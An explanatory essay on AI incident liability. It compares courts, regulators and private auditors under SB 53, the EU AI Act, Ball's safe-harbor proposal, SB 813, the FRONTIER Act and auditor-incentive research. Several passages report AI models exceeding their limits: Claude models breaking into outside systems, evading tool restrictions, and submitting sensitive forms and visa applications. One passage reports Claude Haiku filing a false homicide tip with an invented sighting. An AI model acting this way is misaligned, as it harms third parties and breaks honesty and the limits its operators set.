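# Private auditors in place of courts: who decides whether an AI incident was excusable

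## How AI incidents are judged today

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to causing it. In most countries, courts and public agencies decide whether the company that built the system is to blame for a serious incident. Some researchers and legislators now want private auditors to make some of these decisions, mainly because lawsuits are slow and few judges or officials can examine a large AI model themselves.

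Public adjudication is a binding decision by a court or government agency on facts, fault and remedy, made under public rules and open to appeal. A private determination is a decision on the same questions by a body outside the state. An incident is excusable if the AI's developer met the required standard of conduct and therefore deserves no penalty or liability. The severity of the outcome doesn't determine whether the developer met that standard, since even a careful company can have a terrible accident and carelessness doesn't always cause harm.

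In the more common proposals, a government would approve private bodies, usually called independent verification organizations, to check developers in advance. If something later went wrong, a certificate from one of these bodies would count in the developer's favor. Few proposals would have an auditor decide directly whether an incident was excusable.

### What counts as a serious incident

A serious incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system causes grave harm or escapes its developer's control in a way that could cause such harm. Each law defines the term differently.

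California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its term is "critical safety incident". Any of four events qualifies:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
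- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic" here means that a single incident of certain listed kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the deception trigger can apply before any harm occurs.

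Under SB 53, the developer must report the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must give the date, a short plain description, why the event qualifies as a reportable incident and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to address fault, and the office has no power to rule on it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report or that breaks its own safety framework (its published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks). A developer that suffers a catastrophe owes no penalty under SB 53 if it reported on time and kept to its framework.

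The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition covers an incident that causes a single death but excludes near misses.

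The EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also investigate the incident themselves, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

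### Audit, investigation and adjudication

People often use these words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about private auditors comes from that.

An audit checks whether a developer meets a stated requirement. It can take place without an incident, and it need not have consequences. New York City, for example, requires employers who use AI in hiring to publish audit results, but the law does not oblige them to act on the findings, as Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Comes After Harm?*.

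A thorough investigation can establish what happened and why without assigning blame. American air accident investigations are designed this way. The National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of a crash, and federal law bars the use of its reports in suits for damages. Something similar has begun in AI. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It also announced an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR.

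In its own assessment of the incidents, Anthropic identified two recurring problems, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Recklessness here means Claude's willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, not the grade of fault that courts use. An analysis of Claude's transcripts cannot settle whether Anthropic was reckless, or even careless, in how it set up the tests.

Whether an AI incident was excusable is a question for adjudication, which means deciding who is at fault and what follows. The adjudicator compares the facts with a standard of conduct and attaches a consequence. In American injury suits, the standard is usually reasonable care, and failing to meet it is negligence. An auditor who certifies a developer in January has not decided whether an accident in June was excusable, but a law can treat the certificate as if it settled that question, so that a judgment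 about compliance replaces a judgment about blame.

### What public adjudication supplies

Courts do more than produce an answer. A private body that took over their work would have to supply these things in some other way, or go without them:

- Power to compel evidence. Each side in an American civil suit can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath, and a judge can punish refusal.
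- A neutral decider. A federal judge who owns a single share in one of the parties has to step aside.
- A contest between parties. The injured person has a lawyer whose job is to attack the developer's account, and the developer has one to attack hers.
- Public reasons, which let outsiders see why the developer won or lost and check the argument.
- A remedy, such as damages, a fine or an order to stop.
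- Precedent. A ruling tells the next developer what the law expects, and a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it.
- Appeal to judges who had no part in the original decision.

Agencies that decide cases offer most of the items on this list in weaker form. Even courts provide several of them only when a case reaches judgment, and most civil suits settle before then. A fair comparison would therefore be between private auditors and courts as they work in practice, including cases that end without a judgment.

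### Who judges now

The developer is usually the first to judge an AI incident, and often no one else does. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on October 9, 2026, describes Claude models taking actions on real websites that they should not have taken. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape limits in their own tools. Anthropic judged that the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It withheld the names of the organizations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are decent reasons, but they leave outsiders with little means of checking whether the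 impact was minimal.

One organization, Anthropic, did come forward. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, filled in a tip form about unsolved murders on a Philadelphia police website. The model had been assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had forbidden it to buy things, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

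Either side could use that last fact. The company's lawyer might argue that the company had set sensible limits and that nobody foresaw the gap the model found. A lawyer for the police might answer that anyone who sends an automated system to random live web pages should expect forms and should have forbidden them. Nobody has adjudicated between these arguments.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026). They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", as Bot Mutiny reported. Anthropic's notice came 81 days after the tip was submitted. The case probably meets none of SB 53's triggers, since it did no serious harm, but it shows a weakness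 in reporting deadlines like SB 53's. In both California and Europe, the 15 days start when the company learns of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring can stay within the deadline for as long as it fails to notice.

Anthropic also chose its own remedy. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior, and said it was changing its training. These may well be the right measures, but Anthropic itself established the facts, rated their severity and decided the response. The injured party's only part in the process was to issue a statement.

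The government's role is mostly to receive reports. The same day Anthropic briefed the White House, Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported the administration's response in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, now requires AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The force called this a national security obligation, but its statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalties, as Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.

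The reports added details that Anthropic's public account had left vague. A State Department official said that one of the company's models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August, and that the department had processed none of them. Officials also said that the activity had stopped. According to Aydogan, Anthropic had told them so. A body that receives such reports knows more than the public, but it still relies on the developer's version of events, and it has not said whether the developer was at fault.

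Courts can decide whether an AI incident was excusable, and the best-known American attempt to get such a ruling about a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, the company's founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with the service's characters. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law could offer a remedy for them.

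On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando let most of the claims go ahead, including negligence. She was not prepared to hold at that point that the chatbot's output was speech. She also ruled that the app was a product under product liability law, so far as the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas or expressions in it. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, on terms they did not make public.

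No court decided whether Character Technologies had taken reasonable care, whether the app was defective or whether it caused the boy's death, and no court gave a final ruling on the speech defense. A neutral judge heard both sides on the threshold questions and published reasons, and Garcia presumably received some money. The case gave other developers only one trial judge's preliminary ruling, which other courts may find persuasive but need not follow.

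### How often anyone investigates

Xiao and colleagues tried to count the responses to AI harms of every kind. They used all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a public, volunteer-maintained repository of AI incidents. They drew up a list of ten kinds of response from 200 incidents that had led to something tangible, such as a refund or a redesign. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, read each entry with its linked news articles and label which responses had occurred and who had carried them out.

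| Response | Incidents (of 1,060) | Most frequent actor |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 (51%) | AI companies (489) |
| Investigation | 357 (34%) | Regulators and government bodies (220) |
| Start of legal action | 176 (17%) | Affected users (84) |
| Fine, prosecution, dismissal or similar | 114 (11%) | Regulators and government bodies (101) |
| Compensation | 65 (6%) | AI companies (53) |

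After regulators, the most frequent investigators were the media, with 77 incidents, and AI companies, with 72. So public bodies still do most of the investigating that reaches the news. Their investigations also seem to be the ones that have consequences. Spain's data protection authority fined a company for using facial recognition without proper consent, whereas the design-software firm Figma reviewed one of its own AI features and never fully disclosed the findings. Few of the lawsuits had been resolved when the study ended, and it lists Garcia's only as filed.

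The repository draws mainly on news coverage, so it misses quiet incidents and internal reviews that no reporter heard about, and its count of 72 company investigations is probably too low. In a check of 200 incidents, the model's labels matched human labels for the type of response 87% of the time, but for the actor only 79% of the time. The gap between 77 and 72 is therefore too small to be meaningful, though the regulators' lead is large enough to remain even with considerable error. The "investigation" category is also broad, covering government audits, companies' internal audits and investigative journalism. Many of the regulators' cases involved breaches of existing privacy law, which are much easier to judge than an accident with a frontier model.

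A larger gap, for the question of excuse, is that none of the ten responses is a finding that the developer did nothing wrong. When Tesla released vehicle logs that pointed to driver error in a crash, the study counted this as a public statement, which is reasonable because Tesla was clearing itself. If a regulator had investigated the same crash and cleared Tesla, the study would have recorded an investigation with no penalty, much as it would have if the regulator had dropped the case.

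A newer and larger study also doesn't show how often anyone outside the company has examined an AI incident and excused the developer, so that figure remains unknown. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,705 entries from three incident repositories, with one news article per entry, and classifies the responses in 6,893 of them. Its categories include legal and regulatory action and "Avoidance & Denial". But it records what the press reported, and it warns that a reported lawsuit or payment may not have happened as described.

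## How much legal weight a private finding should carry

Suppose a fraudster uses an AI model to empty a retiree's savings account, and she sues the model's developer for negligence. Three months earlier, a licensed private auditor had given the developer a clean report. What the report does to her lawsuit depends on the effect that legislators have chosen for it. From weakest to strongest, the options are:

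- No effect. The case goes ahead as if the audit had never happened.
- Evidence of due care. The developer can put the report before the jury, the retiree can attack it, and the jury gives it whatever weight it likes.
- A rebuttable presumption. The court assumes that the developer took due care until the retiree proves otherwise.
- A safe harbor with exceptions. The retiree loses even if the developer was careless, unless she can show something worse, such as gross negligence (an extreme departure from reasonable care).
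- A final and binding decision. The auditor has already decided the case, and the court only enforces the result.

Moving from evidence to a presumption of care changes little in an ordinary negligence suit, because the retiree already has to prove that the developer was careless. The presumption still helps the developer slightly, because a judge may throw out a thin case sooner and the jury hears an instruction in the developer's favor. A legislature can strengthen the presumption by requiring stronger proof to overcome it. Moving from a presumption to a safe harbor changes much more, because proof of ordinary carelessness is then no longer enough for the retiree to win.

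None of the main American proposals would make a private finding final and binding. Arbitration decisions are, but only for parties who agreed to arbitrate, and a law that imposed arbitration on injured strangers would run into constitutional limits. The strongest proposed effect is the safe harbor in Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). California's SB 813 contained a presumption when it was introduced in 2025, but the version that became law in 2026 treats an audit as evidence. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is at the weak end because under it no audit shields a developer from liability.

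### Ball's safe harbor

Dean Ball wrote his proposal as a fellow at Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI, and at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. Under his scheme, a legislature sets up a commission of officials and outside experts. The commission licenses private bodies that are technically and legally competent and independent of the AI industry. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security. A developer that wants a certificate picks a body, meets its standards and submits to a yearly audit.

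Developers who choose to take part are protected from all tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful injury or loss) for harm that other people cause by misusing their models. A developer loses this protection if its own conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.

The commission also periodically audits and re-licenses the private bodies. It can revoke the license of a body that was itself negligent, for instance by ignoring a client's breaches, and every developer that the body had certified then loses its protection. Ball means this as a deterrent. If developers all choose the most lenient auditor, they can all lose their protection because of one client's disaster. He calls revocation a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use, because the commission has a strong reason not to punish a careless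 auditor when doing so would expose several careful companies to lawsuits.

In the retiree's case, the certificate would make ordinary carelessness by the developer irrelevant. Her claim would fail unless her lawyer could show gross negligence, recklessness or deceit. A court would presumably decide that, since Ball defines these exceptions by what would "legally qualify". The auditor would never judge the fraud itself, but its earlier judgment would change what her lawyer has to prove in court.

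The safe harbor is also narrower than its name suggests. It covers only tort claims over misuse by others, so consumer protection and civil rights statutes still apply. Ball keeps developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as when a model escapes its secure environment and harms outsiders. The protection therefore excludes loss of control, one of the main kinds of serious incident. The false police tip and the visa applications of 2026 came from Anthropic's own work with its models, so a certificate would not have protected Anthropic against a suit over either.

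Before a court knew whether the safe harbor applied, it would have to decide where misuse ends and a defective product begins. Many cases would fall near that line. Megan Garcia's complaint was about how a chatbot treated a boy who was using the app for its intended purpose, conversation. A business might give an AI agent a harmless instruction, and the agent might damage a stranger's computer system. It is hard to call either case misuse.

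Ball offers softer versions. The safe harbor could stop at a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage or some number of deaths. Above it, the developer would get only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. Ball notes that someone would have to estimate the damage before there is a lawsuit, so the statute would have to name a neutral assessor. Alternatively, a presumption could replace the safe harbor and extend to all tort claims. That protection would be weaker but would apply to more cases, including a model that escaped. Ball expects that some developers would then not bother to join.

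### His case against the courts

Ball's main argument is an analogy with utilities. Nobody can sue the telephone company because a swindler used a telephone, or the power company because a criminal used electricity. Ball expects AI to become a similar platform, on which other people build nearly everything. Under negligence law, a company's liability depends on which harms it could reasonably have foreseen, and he finds it hard to think of a harm that the maker of human-level intelligence could not foresee. Taken to its limit, he argues, liability for misuse would hold one company responsible for the misdeeds of a whole civilization.

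The analogy is poor in one respect, because a power company can't tell a fraudster's electricity from anyone else's, while an AI developer trains its model to refuse some requests and can watch for illicit use unless it has released the model's weights. Ball lists monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) among the jobs for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. He also accepts that a sound system must make developers bear some of the cost of the harm their models enable, but he would have private auditors enforce precautions in advance. The disagreement is therefore about whether a yearly audit by a body the developer picked pushes a company to be as careful as the fear of a lawsuit does. Ball points out that telephone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated in America, but that regulation is compulsory,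 whereas his would be optional.

Ball's more practical complaint is that almost all tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts rarely establish the facts or set a precedent. He is right. *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability* (Beider and Elliott, 2003), a Congressional Budget Office study that Ball cites, reports that 97% of the tort cases that ended in federal district courts in fiscal year 2000 did so before a verdict. (About 95% of tort suits are in state courts, which the figure doesn't cover.) *Garcia* also ended before a verdict. But a safe harbor would not produce more findings. It would end many misuse claims before either side had gathered much evidence, and Ball's outline doesn't require the private body to investigate an incident or publish what it learns.

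Ball also objects that judges and randomly chosen jurors with no expertise in AI would write the first real standards for it, in whatever order accidents brought them cases. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Victims sue whoever has the most money. If the AI agent Manus, which a Chinese startup built partly on Anthropic's models, had harmed someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however small its part. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set the American industry back more than a month in its race with China.

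Some of this is fair, but jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides, and Ball credits reforms since the 1980s, including stricter rules on scientific evidence and caps on some damages, with making the system more predictable. Beider and Elliott leave open whether juries award punitive damages arbitrarily. They also cite 1996 state trials from 45 of the country's 75 largest counties, in which plaintiffs won 48% of the time and the median award to a winner was $31,000. About half of those cases were car accidents, so they are a poor guide to a trial about a frontier model, but they do suggest that the enormous verdicts in the news are unusual.

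#### The 50% and 85% figures

Ball writes that victims receive roughly 50% of the compensation awarded in tort litigation, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a public fund for people harmed by vaccines. Beider and Elliott give the first figure and the number on which the second is based, but neither figure means quite what Ball's wording suggests.

Their estimate for tort is 46 cents of each dollar, and the dollar in question is everything the system costs directly, which is more than the compensation it awards. The rest divides as follows:

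| Where each dollar of direct tort costs went, 2001 | Cents |
|---|---|
| Victims | 46 |
| Insurers' administrative costs | 21 |
| Victims' lawyers | 19 |
| Defense costs | 14 |

Victims kept 46 of the 65 cents in compensation that went to them and their lawyers, or about 71%.

The vaccine figure subtracts only the program's administrative costs, which were 15% of its spending and don't include the claimants' lawyers. If we also leave claimants' lawyers out of tort's overhead, the comparison becomes 65% for tort against 85% for the vaccine program. Beider and Elliott warn that the comparison is "not entirely apt" for this reason, among others, but they still conclude that tort is an expensive way to compensate people.

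The tort estimates come from the consulting firm Tillinghast-Towers Perrin. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, calls them flawed and objects that about half of the "costs" are payments from wrongdoers to victims. That is a good objection to using the total as a measure of waste, but it doesn't change how each dollar is divided. The estimates are also about 25 years old.

Even if the figures were perfect, they would support a compensation fund for AI injuries, which Ball does not propose. The vaccine program pays injured people from a fund whether or not the manufacturer was careless. Under Ball's proposal, the retiree could still sue the fraudster, if she could find him and he had any money left, but she would get nothing from a certified developer that had merely been careless.

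Beider and Elliott concluded that the case for tort has to rest on fairness or deterrence, and that nobody had good data on how much it deters. They also considered a public version of Ball's idea, which would exempt products from liability if a federal regulator had certified them as safe. The regulator's standards would presumably limit any rise in injuries. But companies would have less reason to take precautions that the regulations didn't require, and industries would press the regulator to cover more products.

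The worry about precautions that aren't required seems especially serious for AI, because the precaution that matters is often one nobody has written down. Anthropic's instructions to the model that sent the false police tip omitted such a precaution, and an auditor's checklist could easily have omitted it too. In a negligence suit, someone can argue afterwards that a reasonable company would have thought of it.

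### California's SB 813

California considered a milder form of liability protection, then dropped it. Fathom was the bill's source, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), so Ball's paper and the bill share a background.

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the official summaries of the California bill's successive versions. Under the 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, for three years at a time. These bodies would have certified AI models and applications, and decertified any that no longer met their requirements. In a suit for personal injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care if the model was certified at the time of the injury.

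This presumption was weaker than Ball's safe harbor, since the injured person could still win by proving ordinary carelessness. It was also broader, because it didn't depend on misuse by a customer. A developer whose certified model had escaped and hurt someone could have claimed it. The certificate covered the model, whereas Ball would certify the company, on the grounds that developers now update their models almost weekly. Those updates could have led the parties to argue in court about whether the auditor had certified the version that did the damage.

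The January 2026 amendments removed the presumption. They also replaced the attorney general with a new state commission and renamed the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs). The legislature later dropped the commission and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency. The scope of the audits also narrowed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes a mid-2026 version in which an audit could check whether a model complied with state law, or assess it against "an advanced safety standard". In the final text, an audit assesses the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law.

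Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. CIO Dive reported that he signed it together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

The enacted text, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to develop its criteria for approving IVOs. Nobody has to hire an IVO. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make a company liable, and the state does not endorse any AI model. The law addresses lawsuits in a single sentence: when someone claims that a defendant's AI caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

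So verification in California counts as evidence. The jury may hear about the audit and still find the company negligent, and the injured person has to prove no more than before. American courts already tend to let a defendant show that it followed its industry's standards, so the sentence probably does little more than prevent an argument about whether the jury may hear about the audit.

The wording makes the *fact* of an audit relevant without mentioning the result, so it also covers a company that failed its audit. A court would surely want to know the outcome, and an injured person's lawyer could use a bad report to show that the company knew of a weakness and did not fix it. The sentence applies to companies that modify or use AI as well as those that develop it. The audit must have followed an identified standard, but a state-approved IVO need not have carried it out. No audit can meet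 that condition until the agency identifies standards.

This may give companies little reason to volunteer. California kept audits voluntary, as in Ball's design, but removed the reward meant to encourage companies to participate. Insurers or large customers may come to demand audits, which would give companies another reason to volunteer. Otherwise, the companies most likely to sign up are those that expect to do well, whose audits the public needs least.

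### Compulsory audits

A legislature can require audits without offering anything in return, and recent American bills have taken this approach. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required third-party audits and overridden some state AI laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Seven weeks later, they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as part of the same framework. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

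*A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies independent audits as the main difference between Illinois's SB 315 and the earlier laws in California and New York.

| Measure | Independent audit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Twice a year for large developers, by a licensed IVO | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly compliance audit; for the largest developers, also an IVO assessment at least every six months | Introduced July 23, 2026; still in committee in early September |
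| Illinois SB 315 | Required, by a third party | Passed the legislature by early June 2026; probably now law |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The entry for Illinois is an inference from ARI's August count of three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks, since California and New York account for only two. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

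In New York, a large developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The system includes no auditor, so courts will have a private finding to weigh only if a developer commissions one.

Of the four, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed about what follows from an auditor's finding. A company falls into the lower tier if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. It must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also retain an IVO to judge whether its framework and practices are adequate.

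The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Courts often explain negligence as a weighing of costs against risks too, but the question in a negligence suit is usually whether a particular precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. A hugely beneficial model can pass the bill's test even though its developer skipped a cheap safeguard, and the injured person's lawyer will focus on that safeguard. Even an excellent IVO's favorable assessment would therefore be fairly weak evidence of due care.

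Under the bill, an IVO recommends corrections and may refer violations to the attorney general, but it cannot punish a company. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can order the company to suspend or restrict the model. To obtain a penalty, the federal attorney general or a participating state attorney general must go to court. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The earlier draft had the same daily maximum, as ArcaMax reported.

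A company can face that penalty for breaking its own published framework, but not for a poor assessment alone. It does have to respond to a poor assessment in writing, and the Commerce Department receives the IVO's opinion of the response.

The bill's provisions on audits and assessments give a developer no protection in return for a clean report, but they do protect the IVO. If a catastrophic risk comes true in a model that a licensed IVO assessed, victims cannot sue the IVO for carelessness. They can sue only over death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil suits. An IVO that followed the rules is protected from these suits too.

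One argument for this immunity is that liability for a single catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor, so few firms would enter the business without it. But the more a court or agency relies on a finding, the more important it is to hold someone accountable for a careless one. The bill does this mainly through licensing. The Commerce Department must revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had caught the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out.

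### Leaving the decision with government

Under ARI's blueprint, a federal regulator would set minimum safety standards for a handful of developers, and government examiners would check compliance. Private verifiers might join later, in one field of risk at a time, once an official had certified that enough capable ones existed. The government would still impose every penalty and make the final decision on whether a developer had met its obligations. No examination, government or private, would give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption in its favor.

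The blueprint depends on a distinction between compliance and adequacy. Compliance means that a developer did what it promised in its published framework, and ARI regards checking this as technical work that the government can delegate. Adequacy means that the framework is good enough to meet the federal standards. ARI would never delegate that judgment, because it influences the next round of standards. Whether an incident was excusable is much more like a question of adequacy, because a developer can follow a poor framework exactly and still deserve blame.

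ARI stops just short of "no effect" on the scale. Its blueprint rules out immunity and presumptions but would not stop a developer from showing a favorable examination to a jury, so the result in a lawsuit could be much like California's.

ARI disagrees with the FRONTIER Act about the auditor's own liability. ARI would accept some protection at first, while government examiners were doing the same examinations, to help a market for verifiers develop. It would reduce that protection once the government relied mainly on the private examinations. ARI says there "could be nothing worse" for frontier safety than a thriving market of verifiers who are immune from the consequences of their own negligence.

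Ball would reply that government cannot do this work. Agencies adopt new technology slowly, he argues, and a single regulator gives every threatened profession one place to lobby. His best example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on AI chips. It has lacked the money and computer systems it needs, although both parties support its mission. ARI thinks government can keep the necessary expertise but may not be able to examine every developer often enough, which is why it leaves room for private verifiers. ARI also calls for dedicated funding, but Ball's example suggests that this may be hard to get even with support from both parties.

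The two plans differ in what happens when the examiners fail. Under ARI's plan, an injured person can still sue and prove carelessness. Under Ball's, a lax auditor's approval also blocks her lawsuit, unless the developer was grossly negligent or worse. No one yet knows how good AI auditors will be, because hardly any have done this work. That seems a strong reason to give their findings little legal weight at first. A legislature can add weight once the auditors have a record, but it would find it much harder to take a safe harbor back from companies that had come to depend on it. But if findings carry little weight, few companies will volunteer for audits and the auditors will build little record, which is an argument for making audits compulsory.

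### Whether anyone asks auditors to rule on excuse

None of these proposals would have an auditor decide outright that an incident was excusable. Ball's comes closest, because it lets the private body withdraw a developer's protection. He doesn't specify whether a withdrawal would apply to harm that had already happened. If it would, an auditor reviewing its client after a wave of fraud would in practice decide whether the victims could sue for ordinary carelessness. An auditor chosen by the developer would then be deciding, in effect, whether the incident was excusable. If a withdrawal applied only to future harm, it would help only later victims. California's 2025 bill avoided the question by making protection depend on whether the model was certified on the day of the injury.

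The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a different role after a critical safety incident. The Commerce Department could order a new assessment from an IVO, which would report any failures it found and recommend corrections. ARI's blueprint also allows an incident report to trigger a special examination. In both, the auditor would look for weaknesses, and the government and the courts would still decide who was to blame. But a report that a developer's safeguards had failed could reach a jury and be very persuasive, even if nobody had asked the auditor whether a reasonable company would have done better.

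## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under Ball's plan and the FRONTIER Act, developers hire their own auditors. Illinois chose the same arrangement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Starting in January 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

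An auditor who hopes a client will renew the contract has a reason to please that client. Even an honest auditor may, after months of working with a company, read an ambiguous log in its favor without noticing. Litigants don't hire judges partly because a judge who needed one side's goodwill to get the next case would have the same problem.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor has found something awkward and is deciding whether to overlook it. If only money matters, leniency pays when:

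future fees it secures > chance of exposure × loss on exposure

An auditor caught being too lenient would pay damages, lose other clients and perhaps lose its license. Suppose a lenient report secures $6 million in future fees and exposure would cost the auditor $40 million. The auditor can then expect to profit from leniency only if the chance of exposure is below 15%. The expected loss is $4 million at a 10% chance of exposure and $8 million at 20%.

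Now suppose a regulator assigns auditors at random. The client can't reward a lenient report with another contract, so leniency loses the auditor money at either chance of exposure. The client could still offer a bribe or a job. The auditor might also skimp on the work, because random assignment adds no reason to be thorough.

Auditors have more to gain from leniency if a favorable finding blocks lawsuits, as under Ball's safe harbor, because developers will pay more for one. Their leniency is also less likely to be exposed, since a lawsuit is one of the few ways outsiders can get a developer's documents. Immunity for auditors also encourages leniency. If $25 million of the $40 million loss were damages, a law that blocked suits against the auditor would reduce the loss to $15 million, and leniency would be profitable even at a 20% chance of exposure.

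### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit, and most of the plants hired and paid a private firm to do it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

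- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which usually wouldn't have covered the required tests.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

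Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, presumably because their owners expected the regulator to see the true numbers.

Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new rules. So the improvement doesn't seem to come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

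In the model's terms, random assignment and central payment removed the future fees, re-checks raised the chance of exposure, and accuracy pay raised the cost of a false report. Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped by itself. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, re-checks alone would do little while a reputation for leniency still brought in clients.

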